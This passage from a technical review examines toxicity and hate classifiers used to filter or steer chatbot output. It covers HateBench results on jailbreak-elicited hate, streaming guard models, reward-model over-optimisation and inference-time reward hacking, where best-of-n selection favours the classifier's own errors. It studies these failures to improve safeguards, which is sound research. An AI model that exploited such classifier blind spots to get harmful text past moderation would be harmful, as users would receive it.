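| LFTW | Shen and colleagues | 0.844 | 0.710 | 0.660 |
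| LFTW | Becker and colleagues | 0.907 | 0.664 | 0.549 |
| TweetHate | Shen and colleagues | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |
| TweetHate | Becker and colleagues | 0.909 | 0.746 | 0.663 |

Every classifier again did worse on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, and F1 was again higher on machine-written than on human text in 46 of 48 comparisons. The individual numbers are not directly comparable, because Becker and colleagues describe F1 as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which leaves out the harmless class. This alone can explain why Perspective API's score on GPT-3.5 rose from 0.878 to 0.933. They also chose each classifier's threshold to maximise F1 on the data, which a developer without labels could not do.

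The new samples could not settle whether hate from newer models is harder to detect. GPT-5-nano, GPT-OSS and the current version of GPT-4 produced no hateful samples, even with the jailbreak prompts. Recall therefore cannot be measured for these models, and every flagged sample is a false positive. Mistral-Instruct, with 7 billion parameters, was the only newer model that wrote any hate, in 1,253 of its 1,836 samples. Becker and colleagues conclude that detection is still significantly worse on newer models such as GPT-4 and GPT-5, but their GPT-5 data can support at most a claim about over-blocking.

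On the new collection as a whole, F1 ranged from 0.725 to 0.891, and OpenAI's newer moderation model, omni-moderation, scored highest. Becker and colleagues could not label the whole collection by hand, so they used another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, which they think may have favoured OpenAI's classifier. When they tested GPT-5-mini on the original samples, it labelled 18% of the harmless ones hateful and 7% of the hateful ones harmless. If GPT-5-mini labels a harmless text hateful, a classifier that makes the same mistake is counted as correct, so the scores can hide over-blocking.

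Becker and colleagues also noticed that the jailbreak prompts led to profanity even in samples that were not hateful. GPT-4's swearing may therefore reflect those prompts more than how it writes for ordinary users, for whom the over-blocking could be much milder.

### Two classifiers on the same conversations

Both HateBench studies used text written on request. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 real conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had shared publicly. They ran Detoxify, which was trained on Jigsaw's comments, on the conversations with a threshold of 0.1. They also ran OpenAI's moderation service, using its own flag.

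| Share of turns flagged | Detoxify | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|
| User turns | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| Model turns | 1.6% | 3.2% |

Detoxify flagged user turns as toxic more than twice as often as model turns overall, and flagged them more often on all five platforms. But OpenAI's service flagged model turns slightly more often overall, and more often on every platform except Claude, which supplied less than 1% of the conversations.

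Yan and colleagues think the two classifiers are calibrated to different styles, one to user writing and the other to assistant writing. This fits the classifiers' training, but other differences may also explain the results. The classifiers use different definitions of harm, and they scored slightly different sets of turns because Detoxify does not support every language. Length could matter too, since the average model turn was about eight times as long as the average user turn. Without human labels, nobody can tell which classifier was more accurate on user turns or model turns. A developer comparing two chatbots, or one chatbot before and after an update, could reach opposite conclusions depending on the classifier.

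Yan and colleagues also found that conversations with more toxic user turns had more toxic replies. The rank correlation was between 0.45 and 0.66 for every platform and classifier. Base rates therefore differ between prompts in real use, which is the condition under which redrawing increases leakage. However, a classifier that reacts to a conversation's topic would also produce some of this correlation.

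### Other languages

Most of this evidence is in English. Lin and colleagues removed the few non-English prompts they found, and Shen and colleagues considered only classifiers that process English. Real traffic includes more languages. English made up 61.8% of ShareChat, Japanese 18.0%, and 93 other languages the rest.

Some deployment text is in languages the classifier doesn't support. Detoxify's multilingual version supports languages that make up only 72.9% of ShareChat, so Yan and colleagues had to exclude the rest from their Detoxify results. If a deployed filter accepts text in unsupported languages without scoring it, its false-negative rate in those languages is 100%.

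When a classifier does accept the language, the results are uneven. Some of the most direct evidence comes from Sabadin and colleagues' tests on HateCheck's translations, where even the larger Qwen3Guard did little better than chance on implicit hate in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin script. Becker and colleagues point to further work from 2025 and 2026. PolyGuard reports better moderation across 17 languages, while SEAHateCheck, a set of test cases in low-resource languages of South-East Asia, revealed persistent failures on slang and implicit hate. Becker and colleagues also cite a finding that multilingual models used with prompts often do worse than fine-tuned classifiers on real-world data, even where they do better on constructed test cases.

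These studies test hate classifiers on human-written or constructed text. None measures what happens when a classifier controls a chatbot's output in a language the classifier handles badly, so the size of that effect is unknown.

### What labels from the deployment text buy

On ToxicChat, training on labeled prompts from the same source worked better than training on any amount of outside data that Lin and colleagues tried. The training half contains about 5,080 prompts, fewer than 400 of them toxic, and people had read only a little over half of the whole collection. Trained on these prompts, RoBERTa-base reached an F1 of 72.1, although it is a small model by current standards and the researchers did not tune it extensively.

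Hu and colleagues got better results on the same prompts by using the scores a language model gives to possible first words of its reply. When a prompt is toxic, Llama 2 gives a higher score to words that begin a refusal, such as "Sorry" or "Cannot", even if it goes on to answer. The score for "Cannot" alone, with no training, caught 34% of toxic prompts while flagging 1% of harmless ones. A logistic regression over the scores of all possible first tokens, trained on 4,698 harmless and 384 toxic prompts, caught 81%.

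A few hundred toxic examples can therefore be enough for a large improvement, and fewer might do. Lin and colleagues trained RoBERTa on only one amount of ToxicChat data, so their results do not show how its performance grows with the number of labels. Llama Guard was trained on about 10,500 labelled examples, but it had to learn several categories of harm for both prompts and replies.

The number of texts to read depends on how rare toxicity is. At ToxicChat's rate, finding 384 toxic examples means reading about 5,400 random prompts. At a rate of 1%, it means reading 38,400. Screening with an existing classifier saved Lin and colleagues around 60% of the work. But the screen may discard toxic texts that the old classifier cannot recognise, so the new one never learns them. Labelling a random sample of the discarded texts would show how many toxic ones the screen removes.

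Toxic examples generated by a language model can be worse training data than human-written ones, though they seem cheaper. Pletenev and colleagues found that detoxification models, which rewrite toxic text politely, did up to 30% worse when trained on synthetic examples than on human ones. They attribute the gap to repetitive insults in the synthetic text. The problem may be smaller for an output filter, because it judges machine-written text. Even so, the examples should come from the deployed model answering realistic prompts, since toxic text generated on request is likely to be more explicit than what the filter will see.

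Labels also go out of date. When Becker and colleagues sent Shen and colleagues' original prompts to GPT-3.5 again, under the same model name, the number of hateful samples fell from 1,079 to 455 and refusals rose from 335 to 1,043. A developer who relies on a provider's model may need new labels after the provider updates it, even if the developer's own system hasn't changed.

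## Scoring unfinished text during token-by-token steering

Labelled chatbot replies are suitable for training a filter because a filter also scores complete replies. Steering requires a score after every token, while the reply is still unfinished. For a classifier trained on complete texts, this introduces another kind of shift, from whole texts to beginnings, even if the training text came from the same chatbot it controls.

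### The correct score of a beginning

"People like you" could turn into an insult or a compliment. Let s be the text so far and c a continuation that completes it. The correct score of s is the probability that the finished text has the wanted attribute y, averaged over the language model's own continuations:

V(s) = Σ p(c | s) · p*(y | s, c), summed over all continuations c.

This is the classifier's factor in the steering formula, written out in full. The true labelling p* is the same for every language model, but p(c | s) depends on the generator. The same beginning can therefore have different correct scores under two models, or under one model with different prompts or temperature settings.

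Suppose 60% of forum comments that begin "People like you" are toxic, but a safety-trained chatbot gives the phrase a toxic ending only 2% of the time. A classifier trained on the beginnings of forum comments would put the risk at 0.60, thirty times the chatbot's actual rate. For complete texts, the move from forum to chatbot is covariate shift, because each text keeps the same label. For beginnings, it acts like definition shift, because the correct score for the same input changes. Invariant training therefore cannot correct the error.

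FUDGE can make this error because it labels each beginning according to the whole text, which teaches the classifier how sentences in the training text tend to end. A classifier trained only on complete texts may instead treat "People like you" as a short finished comment and miss a real risk.

A little algebra shows what a wrong score does to the output. Let V̂ be the classifier's estimate and N(s) the average of V̂(s, w) over the language model's next tokens w. Multiplying the steered probabilities of all the tokens in a text x gives, up to a constant,

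p(x) · V̂(x) · Π [V̂(s) / N(s)], with the product taken over the unfinished beginnings s of x.

If the scores are correct, every ratio is 1, because the score of a beginning equals the average score one token later. Steering then samples from exactly the distribution the developer wants. In the example, V̂ is 0.40 after the phrase. If the classifier scores all longer beginnings correctly, N is 0.98 and the ratio is 0.41. Harmless replies that contain the phrase lose 59% of their probability relative to replies that avoid it at that point. A filter using the same classifier would keep them, because the classifier scores the finished replies correctly.

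### Reward models that have only learned from complete texts

Some steering methods use a reward model trained on human preferences. People compare two complete replies to a prompt, and training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss,

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

where r is the reward and the logistic function σ turns the difference into a probability. ARGS, a method from 2024, applies such a model directly to beginnings. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove in their Theorem 1 that a reward model trained on full sequences may assign arbitrary rewards to partial ones.

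The proof expresses the reward of a text as a sum of rewards for its tokens. The loss depends only on the totals for complete texts, so a ten-token reply supplies one equation for ten unknowns, and many sets of token rewards fit it equally well. In the extreme case, the last token carries the whole reward and every incomplete prefix scores zero. Steering with that model could change only the last token.

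The theorem describes what the loss permits, but a trained network could still give beginnings sensible scores. To test this, Rashid and colleagues took 40 pairs of human-written summaries and split them into four groups of ten, leaving one group complete and cutting the others to a quarter, a half and three quarters of their length. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair. The reward model's scores matched their choices on 80% of the complete pairs, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of the shortened ones, in order of increasing length, where chance is 50%. Ten pairs per length is a very small sample, and people also find it hard to compare beginnings, so some of the disagreement may come from the human judgements.

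Their fix, PARGS, trains the reward model on the beginnings of texts as well. For each length i, it applies the same loss to the first i tokens of the winner and of the loser, so each beginning gets the same label as its complete text. With unlimited data, the difference between two beginnings' scores then reflects how often texts with the first beginning beat texts with the second.

The table gives average rewards over 100 outputs. A separate reward model for complete texts did the scoring.

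| Method | Summaries of Reddit posts | Dialogue | General prompts (UltraFeedback) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best of ten complete texts | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

PARGS beat ARGS clearly on summaries and narrowly on UltraFeedback (p = 0.04), but the difference on dialogue could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46). ARGS picks the top-scoring token, whereas PARGS samples. When PARGS picked the top token too, its reward on summaries was 2.06, about 0.5 higher than ARGS's. ARGS did much better than no steering on summaries, which suggests that its scores for unfinished text were imperfect but far from arbitrary.

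PARGS still depends on the source of the continuations, which here is the preference data. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) give a small counterexample in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*. The best possible reply and two poor replies share a beginning, A, while a mediocre reply begins with B. In the data, the best reply beats the mediocre one, and the mediocre one beats each of the poor ones. Beginning A has won only one of three comparisons, so PARGS scores it lower than B, although only A can lead to the best reply.

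### Averaging or taking the best completion

The successor to PARGS, called FaRMA, scores a beginning by its best completion. It trains the reward model to satisfy

V(s) = max V(s, w), taken over all next tokens w.

Applying this rule one token at a time gives the reward of the best complete text that starts with s. Training alternates between the usual loss on complete pairs and a squared penalty on the difference between the two sides of the equation. The network scores the entire vocabulary in one pass, so finding the maximum takes little computation. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, a beginning of the best reply never scores below any other beginning.

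FaRMA's average reward on summaries was 2.05, compared with 1.56 for PARGS. On dialogue, the averages were 1.80 and 1.63, a difference no larger than the standard errors.

Rashid and colleagues also criticise averaging rewards over the generator's continuations. In another example, opening text A leads with equal probability to a reply with reward 6 or one with reward −6, while opening text B always leads to a reward of 4. B has the higher average (4 against 0), although A has the higher maximum (6 against 4). They argue that a score should not depend on the generator, because the generator is what is being improved.

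That argument holds if the goal is to find the single best text and later steps can reliably steer away from the −6. Controlled generation as defined by p(x | y) instead aims to sample from the model's ordinary texts that have the attribute, so Bayes' rule requires the average. The maximum is also a poor warning of toxicity. Almost every beginning has some harmless completion, however improbable, so the maximum stays high until the offensive words have appeared.

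An experiment in *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) allows a more direct comparison. The paper presents StreamGuard, a guard model that estimates the expected harm of a reply while another model is writing it. For each partial reply in the training data, four language models wrote four continuations each, and an existing guard model scored all 16. StreamGuard normally learns to predict the mean score. Other versions were trained on the score of the least harmful continuation, which is the counterpart of FaRMA's rule, or of the most harmful one. The table gives percentages, except for F1.

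| Target for each beginning | Unsafe replies caught on time | Unsafe replies never caught | Harmless replies flagged | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 16 continuations | 92.6 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 81.9 |
| Least harmful continuation | 82.5 | 8.6 | 4.1 | 80.9 |
| Most harmful continuation | 95.1 | 3.8 | 6.8 | 79.0 |

Detection is "on time" if it happens by the end of the first sentence that annotators marked unsafe. Scoring by the best completion delayed detection, as one would expect, and barely reduced false alarms.

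In the same study, StreamGuard caught 93.8% of unsafe replies on time with continuations from Llama 3 8B alone, but 85.9% with continuations from Qwen2.5 7B alone. The beginnings and the guard model that scored the continuations were the same, so the difference came from the choice of generator. Kavumba and colleagues mix four models to reduce this dependence, but an average over four models can still be wrong for a fifth model that the guard has to monitor.

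### Estimating the continuations directly

Lookahead methods estimate V(s) for the generator in use. The most direct way is to sample continuations from the generator, score them and train a small model to predict their average score. Controlled decoding (2024) does this, but Rashid and colleagues point out that the small model must be retrained on new samples for every new or updated generator.

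The hidden Markov model of Yidou-Weng and colleagues replaces sampling with an exact sum over a simplified model. At each position, the simplified model is in one of a fixed number of hidden states, and the state determines the probabilities of the next token and the next state. With z for the current state and q for the simplified model's probabilities,

V(s) ≈ Σ q(z | s) · q(y | z), summed over all states z.

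The second factor does not depend on the text so far, so the program computes it once and stores it. The forecast loses detail because it depends on s only through z, which can carry at most 12 bits of information with 4,096 states. An ordinary hidden Markov model made almost the same forecast after "they fired the coach after just one" as after the same words with "employee" in place of "coach". Yidou-Weng and colleagues therefore predict z from the language model's own hidden state, which cut next-token perplexity by 60%. They trained the forecaster on 10 million texts written by the generator.

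On GPT-2 Large, the average worst toxicity score fell from 0.385 to 0.152, compared with 0.302 for FUDGE and 0.363 for GeDi. The fall from 0.254 to 0.015 mentioned earlier is probably in the chance that at least one of several continuations is toxic. Yidou-Weng and colleagues describe it as a fall in average toxicity, but their full results list these numbers as a probability.

Both results are weaker evidence because Perspective API supplied the scores that the toxicity classifier learned from and also graded the output. The experiment shows that lookahead can lower Perspective API's scores very effectively, but without human labels it cannot show how much toxicity remained in the output. The classifier is also simple, combining a separate weight for each token and ignoring word order to keep the sum exact.

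Better forecasting also hardly changed the outcome. The ordinary hidden Markov model, which confused coaches with employees, already reached 0.163 and 0.016. In this test, the classifier probably limits control more than the forecast does.

### Guard models that judge text as it streams

Chatbots usually display a reply as they generate it, so a check at the end comes after the user has read the text. Developers have responded with streaming guard models, which score each new token in the context of the preceding text and can stop the reply. These models share the steering classifiers' problem of scoring unfinished text, although they do not reweight tokens.

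Qwen3Guard has one version that classifies complete text and another that classifies text token by token as it is generated. To train the second, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the developers located the first unsafe token in each training reply. They had several language models continue the reply from each position, and a position became a candidate if at least 85% of the completed texts were unsafe or controversial. A large language model then had to classify the text up to that point as already unsafe. This second check was necessary because some models write harmful continuations whatever the beginning, so the first step flagged some harmless tokens because of the models' habits.

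The table compares the two forms on replies, by average F1.

| Parameters | English: finished | English: streaming | Chinese: finished | Chinese: streaming | 17 languages: finished | 17 languages: streaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 82.0 | 79.2 | 84.9 | 81.9 | 74.2 | 70.6 |
| 4 billion | 83.7 | 81.8 | 87.3 | 84.9 | 78.1 | 75.5 |
| 8 billion | 83.9 | 81.1 | 87.1 | 85.0 | 77.6 | 75.8 |

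The developers put the loss at around two points, but across these nine comparisons it averages 2.6, ranging from 1.8 to 3.6. The two forms also differ in architecture and training labels, so missing context may not explain all of it. However, later context should matter most when harmless text contains dangerous-looking words, and the 8-billion-parameter model's results fit this. With controversial replies counted as unsafe, it lost 4.6 points on XSTest, whose harmless replies share many words with unsafe ones, but only 0.7 on BeaverTails, a more general safety benchmark. *FreoStream* (2026) likewise attributes the over-blocking of sensitive but harmless text to missing future tokens.

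StreamGuard narrows the gap between classifiers that score unfinished replies and those that read finished ones. On six English benchmarks, its average F1 was 81.9, compared with 80.4 for the streaming Qwen3Guard of the same size and 83.6 for the Qwen3Guard version that reads finished replies. A finished-reply version of Qwen3Guard supplied StreamGuard's training scores, so the two systems are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

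Frequent checking also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a guard wrongly flagged each token with probability 0.001, independently of the others, it would stop 39% of harmless 500-token replies. Qwen3Guard and StreamGuard therefore act only after two consecutive tokens are flagged, which would reduce that figure to about 0.05% under the same assumptions. Real errors cluster because neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context, so the true benefit must be smaller. *SentGuard* (2026) instead checks whole sentences and releases each one only after it passes. The user waits slightly longer, but the guard no longer has to classify fragments.

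Other recent guards read the generator's internal activations, as *PGuard* (2026) does at every token. *Kelp* (2025) also supplies a benchmark of language models' real-time outputs, so developers can train and test streaming guards on text that models wrote. This reduces the mismatch in continuations, provided the models in the benchmark resemble the deployed one.

### Cost and robustness compared with filtering

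Steering often takes less computation than generating many complete texts. Rashid and colleagues calculate that scoring ten candidates at each token adds 4.3 times the generator's computation for GPT-2 Large, but only 0.47 times for Llama 2 7B, because their reward model is small compared with Llama. Generating ten complete texts and keeping the best always adds nine times. Steering can be very slow when the reward model is as large as the generator. In the 2025 tests, PARGS took 31 minutes to write 100 summaries, FaRMA took 5, and the unsteered model took 2.

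A filter that stops at the first acceptable text needs far fewer than ten draws when the attribute is common. At the 92.7% acceptance rate in the earlier leakage example, it needs 1.08 on average. Saving computation is therefore a weak reason to steer a chatbot towards non-toxicity when it is already mostly polite.

For robustness, the evidence favours judging complete texts. Best-of-ten earned much higher rewards than PARGS on dialogue and UltraFeedback, although PARGS did slightly better on summaries. The reward comparison may be biased towards best-of-ten, which already selects by a reward model. But best-of-ten also beat PARGS with GPT-4 as an independent judge, by 53% to 36% on dialogue and 52% to 29% on UltraFeedback. These tests measured general quality, so they don't show how the two approaches compare on toxicity under a known shift.

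A developer who replaces the generator can keep a filter's classifier if it still works on the new model's complete replies. Even then, the developer needs to recheck a prefix classifier, because the new model may finish the same partial text differently.

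## How selecting by score changes the text that the classifier must judge

A classifier can be accurate on a chatbot's ordinary replies and still misjudge the replies that reach users. The system chooses those replies by their scores, and a reply can score well because it is good or because the classifier overrates it. Stricter selection favours both kinds. The selected replies therefore differ from the ordinary ones even if users, topics and standards stay the same and the developer trained the classifier on text from the same chatbot.

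### How best-of-n finds the classifier's mistakes

Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are toxic but a classifier wrongly gives them the best possible score, and no other output scores as high. Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs and returns the one with the best score, so it returns one of these toxic outputs whenever it draws at least one. The probability of this is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 4% at n = 4 and 47% at n = 64, up from 1% without selection.

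Selection also removes toxic texts that the classifier recognises. Suppose another 9% of outputs are toxic and score badly, and the remaining 90% are harmless and score well but not perfectly. The user then sees a toxic reply if at least one of the n draws is a toxic text with a perfect score, or if all n draws are toxic texts with bad scores.

| n | Chance that the returned reply is toxic |
|---|---|
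| 1 (no selection) | 10% |
| 2 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 3.9% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 64 | 47% |
| 256 | 92% |

The best choice is n = 2, and from n = 11 upwards the control is worse than none.

A filter with a threshold does better than best-of-n with the same classifier. If it accepts the harmless texts and the toxic ones that wrongly get a perfect score, its leakage is 0.01/0.91, or 1.1%, however often it redraws. The filter treats all passing texts alike, whereas best-of-n always prefers a toxic text with a perfect score to a harmless text with a good one. The filter loses this advantage if most toxic texts that pass score just above the threshold, because best-of-n avoids them and the filter does not.

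### How far selection moves the distribution

The usual measure of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the selected texts, of the logarithm of how much more probable selection has made them. For best-of-n it is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n.

We can derive this formula by ranking all the model's possible outputs by score, with u running from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A text at rank u is selected only if the other n − 1 draws rank below it, so selection multiplies its probability by n · uⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of this factor is log n + (n − 1) · log u. Among the selected texts log u averages −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is exact when no two texts have the same score, and ties can only make the divergence smaller.

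The divergence is 0.64 nats at n = 4, 3.17 at n = 64 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. It grows slowly because it is an average. The factor n · uⁿ⁻¹ is more useful for bounding rare errors because it never exceeds n. An error found in one in 10,000 ordinary outputs can make up at most 0.04% of what best-of-four returns and at most 0.64% of what best-of-64 returns.

If developers test only on ordinary replies, they have to show that such errors occur in fewer than 0.016% of them to be sure that the rate will stay below 1% at n = 64. For 95% confidence, they would need to label about 19,000 ordinary replies without finding an error. Labelling 300 replies selected by best-of-64 without finding an error gives the same assurance.

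### Over-optimised reward models

The standard measurement of this effect, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), concerns reward models. To avoid the cost of human labels, Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled pairs of replies from a version of GPT-3, and they used these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected replies by proxy score and scored the selected replies with the gold model.

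As n grew, the gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curve was

gold score = d · (α − β · d),

where the unselected model scores zero and α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. If the peak were at n = 20, the gain would have disappeared by about n = 10,000. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction at n = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they tolerated more selection.

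The proxies were trained on replies from the same model whose output they later ranked, so selection alone was enough to cause the fall, without any change in the source of the text.

Gao and colleagues separate two causes, the first of which is noise. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance, a reply that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better than average. Selecting by such a score improves replies less than the score suggests, but it still improves them on average. The fall in true quality must therefore have another cause, and they attribute most of it to replies unlike those in training. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well after the extra length stops helping.

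The experiment is limited because the gold and proxy models share an architecture and may share mistakes, and because the gold model only imitates human judgement. The effect of data is also less clear than that of model size. More comparisons gave better gold scores, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study found no explicit law for the amount of preference data.

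### Choosing n, and other corrections

Newer work asks how much selection is safe. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually the one who has overestimated the item's value. They call the setting beyond which true reward falls the hacking threshold, and they use three tools to stay below it:

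- Soft best-of-n, a method from earlier work, draws n texts and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ · score). At λ = 0 every draw has an equal chance, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n.
- Best-of-Poisson, a new method, varies n at random around a chosen average. It closely approximates the reweighting of all possible texts by e^(λ · score), which nobody can compute directly.
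- HedgeTune, also new, finds the best setting for ordinary best-of-n or either of these variants from a sample of texts with both classifier scores and true scores.

In a test where the scores were deliberately made misleading for the top 5% of 60,000 replies, well-tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. When a proxy score conflicted with the true reward across the whole range, it was best not to select by score at all.

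HedgeTune relies on a theorem that true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. Khalaf and colleagues state it too generally, for any bounded true reward. For example, suppose the good texts are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles of score and those above the 99.9th. Best-of-n then returns a good text 40% of the time at n = 1, 61% at n = 3, 5% at n = 40 and 63% at n = 1,000. A developer should therefore check a range of settings and not stop at the first peak. The true scores must also come from a source such as human labels or a more expensive judge, and they apply only to the generator and prompts in the sample.

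Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far best-of-n can fall short of an ideal generator. Let C be the largest factor by which the ideal generator makes any text more probable than the actual model does. If n is at least C, then apart from a constant,

shortfall ≤ R · e^(−n/C) + √(n · ε²).

R is the highest possible reward, and ε² is the average squared error of the scores on the model's ordinary replies. C measures coverage, or how well the model's output already includes the texts the developer wants. The first term is the risk of drawing no good text, and the second is the risk of choosing a bad one because of its score. The second term contains n because selection can make an error up to n times as common.

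For attribute control, the ideal generator produces only the model's acceptable texts, in their usual proportions, so C is 1/p(y), where p(y) is the share of the model's texts that have the attribute. If 90% of a chatbot's replies are already harmless, C is about 1.1 and the first term nearly vanishes after a few draws. More draws then mostly increase the second term, so a large n is justified only when the attribute is rare.

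Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n cannot always reach the best possible guarantee, however well the developer tunes n. Their correction gives each text a weight proportional to

max(0, score − λ)/β.

The correction gives each text a weight that rises linearly with its score above a cut-off λ, and β limits how much weight any text can gain. Drawing more texts then cannot push performance below a fixed floor. The correction was tested on school mathematics problems with a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, and 8,192 draws. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to no selection, while the correction raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the correction raised it by 12.4%. Many of the differences in the experiments were not statistically significant.

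They suspect this is because the answers were simply right or wrong, and in that case, under their theory, a well-chosen n is close to optimal. The same applies to an attribute that a text either has or lacks. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, extend the defence of best-of-n to graded quality. If the goal is to win pairwise comparisons, which people usually use to train and evaluate reward models, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal and the correction of Huang and colleagues can be arbitrarily worse. Too large an n still does harm in their analysis, so they add a variant whose performance does not decay as n grows. The disagreement is therefore about what to optimise and how much a complicated method adds, and neither analysis supports using a large, untuned n.

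Another option is to lower the scores of unusual texts. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trains a small network on the generator's ordinary replies to predict the reward model's internal activations. The network predicts badly on unfamiliar replies, so the method subtracts the prediction error from the score. This requires prompts but no labels. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Llama-3.2-3B with up to 512 draws, when the network was trained only on replies to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

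| Selection by | GSM8K: best n | GSM8K: n = 512 | BigBench-Hard: best n | BigBench-Hard: n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3 | 71.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward minus prediction error | 82.6 | 81.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Prediction error alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty stopped most of the decline on mathematics. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical reply worked best, so typicality was a better guide to correctness than the reward. The extra computation is of the same order as that needed to score the replies.

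This probably would not carry over to toxicity, because a typical reply to a hostile prompt may be hostile, whereas a typical answer to an arithmetic problem is often right. The penalty could also fall on text in an uncommon dialect. Studies have tested all these corrections only for correctness or general quality, not for controlling an attribute.

### Training on what the controlled generator produces

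A more direct repair is to show the classifier its own mistakes:

1. Run the generator with the control switched on.
2. Have people label the texts that it returns.
3. Add these to the training data and retrain the classifier.
4. Repeat, because the new classifier has different errors and will select different texts.

Labels on controlled output are much more informative than labels on ordinary output. In the example above, the classifier wrongly gives a perfect score to about 10 of 1,000 ordinary replies, but to about 474 of 1,000 replies from best-of-64. If retraining removed nine tenths of these errors, the chance of returning one at n = 64 would fall from 47% to 6%. However, the returned texts include few that the classifier wrongly scored as toxic. A developer who trains only on them learns little about over-blocking, and so needs labels on some of the rejected draws as well.

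Gao and colleagues estimate what repetition is worth for reinforcement learning, where training changes the generator itself to raise its reward. They assume that each round covers an equal share of the distance d and that α and β stay the same. Using k rounds instead of one then adds

β · d · log k

to the final gold score. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so going from four rounds to eight gains no more than going from one to two. The part of the shortfall that comes from plain noise remains. The formula must also fail at some point, since log k has no upper limit, and they did not test it with an actual sequence of rounds.

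Most of the effort goes into collecting new labels. In the same study, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Training on the same comparisons four times brought no improvement, while four times as many new ones helped substantially. Labeling toxic text can also harm annotators. In a survey of annotators from Welbl and colleagues' toxicity study, 62% said that the work affected their well-being more negatively than similar tasks without toxic text.

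### The detoxified models of 2021

That study, from DeepMind, is the most detailed early account of what happens to a classifier's judgements after strong control. Welbl and colleagues applied the four-draw filter described earlier, whose classifier was a fine-tuned BERT model, to a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. They also tried PPLM, and retraining the language model after removing every document that Perspective API scored above a limit. At the strictest limit, 0.05, only 22% of the documents remained.

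All the methods lowered automatically measured toxicity. With the filter alone, the probability that at least one of 25 continuations of a toxic prompt scored above 0.5 was 0.31. Combining the filter with the strictest retraining cut that probability to 0.08.

This measure also selects by score, because it counts a prompt as toxic if the highest-scoring of its 25 continuations is above 0.5. If Perspective API wrongly scored just 0.2% of harmless continuations above 0.5, about 5% of prompts would count as toxic even if the model never wrote anything toxic. The 0.05 that remained on non-toxic prompts after filtering could consist entirely of false positives.

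Welbl and colleagues therefore asked people to rate the texts for toxicity. Random sampling would have produced few high scores, so they drew 30% of the texts from those where prompt and continuation together scored above 0.5. At least three of 49 annotators rated each of 300 continuations per method, and the researchers reweighted the averages to correct for the uneven sampling. The average toxicity rating from annotators fell largely in line with the automatic scores.

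After strong detoxification, annotators judged most of the continuations that Perspective API scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. These included a description of a Belgian-style ale, which scored 0.90, and an advertisement for double bass lessons, which scored 0.95. The share of false positives grew with stronger detoxification.

Identity terms were also prominent. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the original model's outputs that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of those from the strictly retrained model, which had no output filter. One of the researchers read 50 random continuations and judged 32% to be clear false positives, 34% toxic and the rest unclear. After retraining, a known bias of toxicity classifiers accounted for a much larger share of what they flagged.

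### Why the high scores were mostly false positives

False positives may have become more common because selecting text by score also selects the classifier's errors, but there are two simpler possible causes. When toxic text becomes rarer, a larger share of flags are wrong, even if the classifier is as good as before. The researchers also favoured high-scoring text when they sampled. Sampling cannot fully explain the increase, because they used much the same procedure for every method, and false positives became more common as the control became stronger.

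Agreement with the annotators helps distinguish between the explanations. The table gives rank correlations between human ratings and the scores from Perspective API and the BERT classifier.

| Source of the texts | Perspective API | BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Strict retraining, using Perspective API | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Output filter, using BERT | 0.35 | 0.62 |
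| Both | 0.17 | 0.43 |

BERT's agreement with people rose slightly, from 0.59 to 0.62, on text chosen by the output filter. It should have fallen if the filter had mainly selected BERT's mistakes. The rise is not surprising, since selecting from four draws can make an error at most four times as common.

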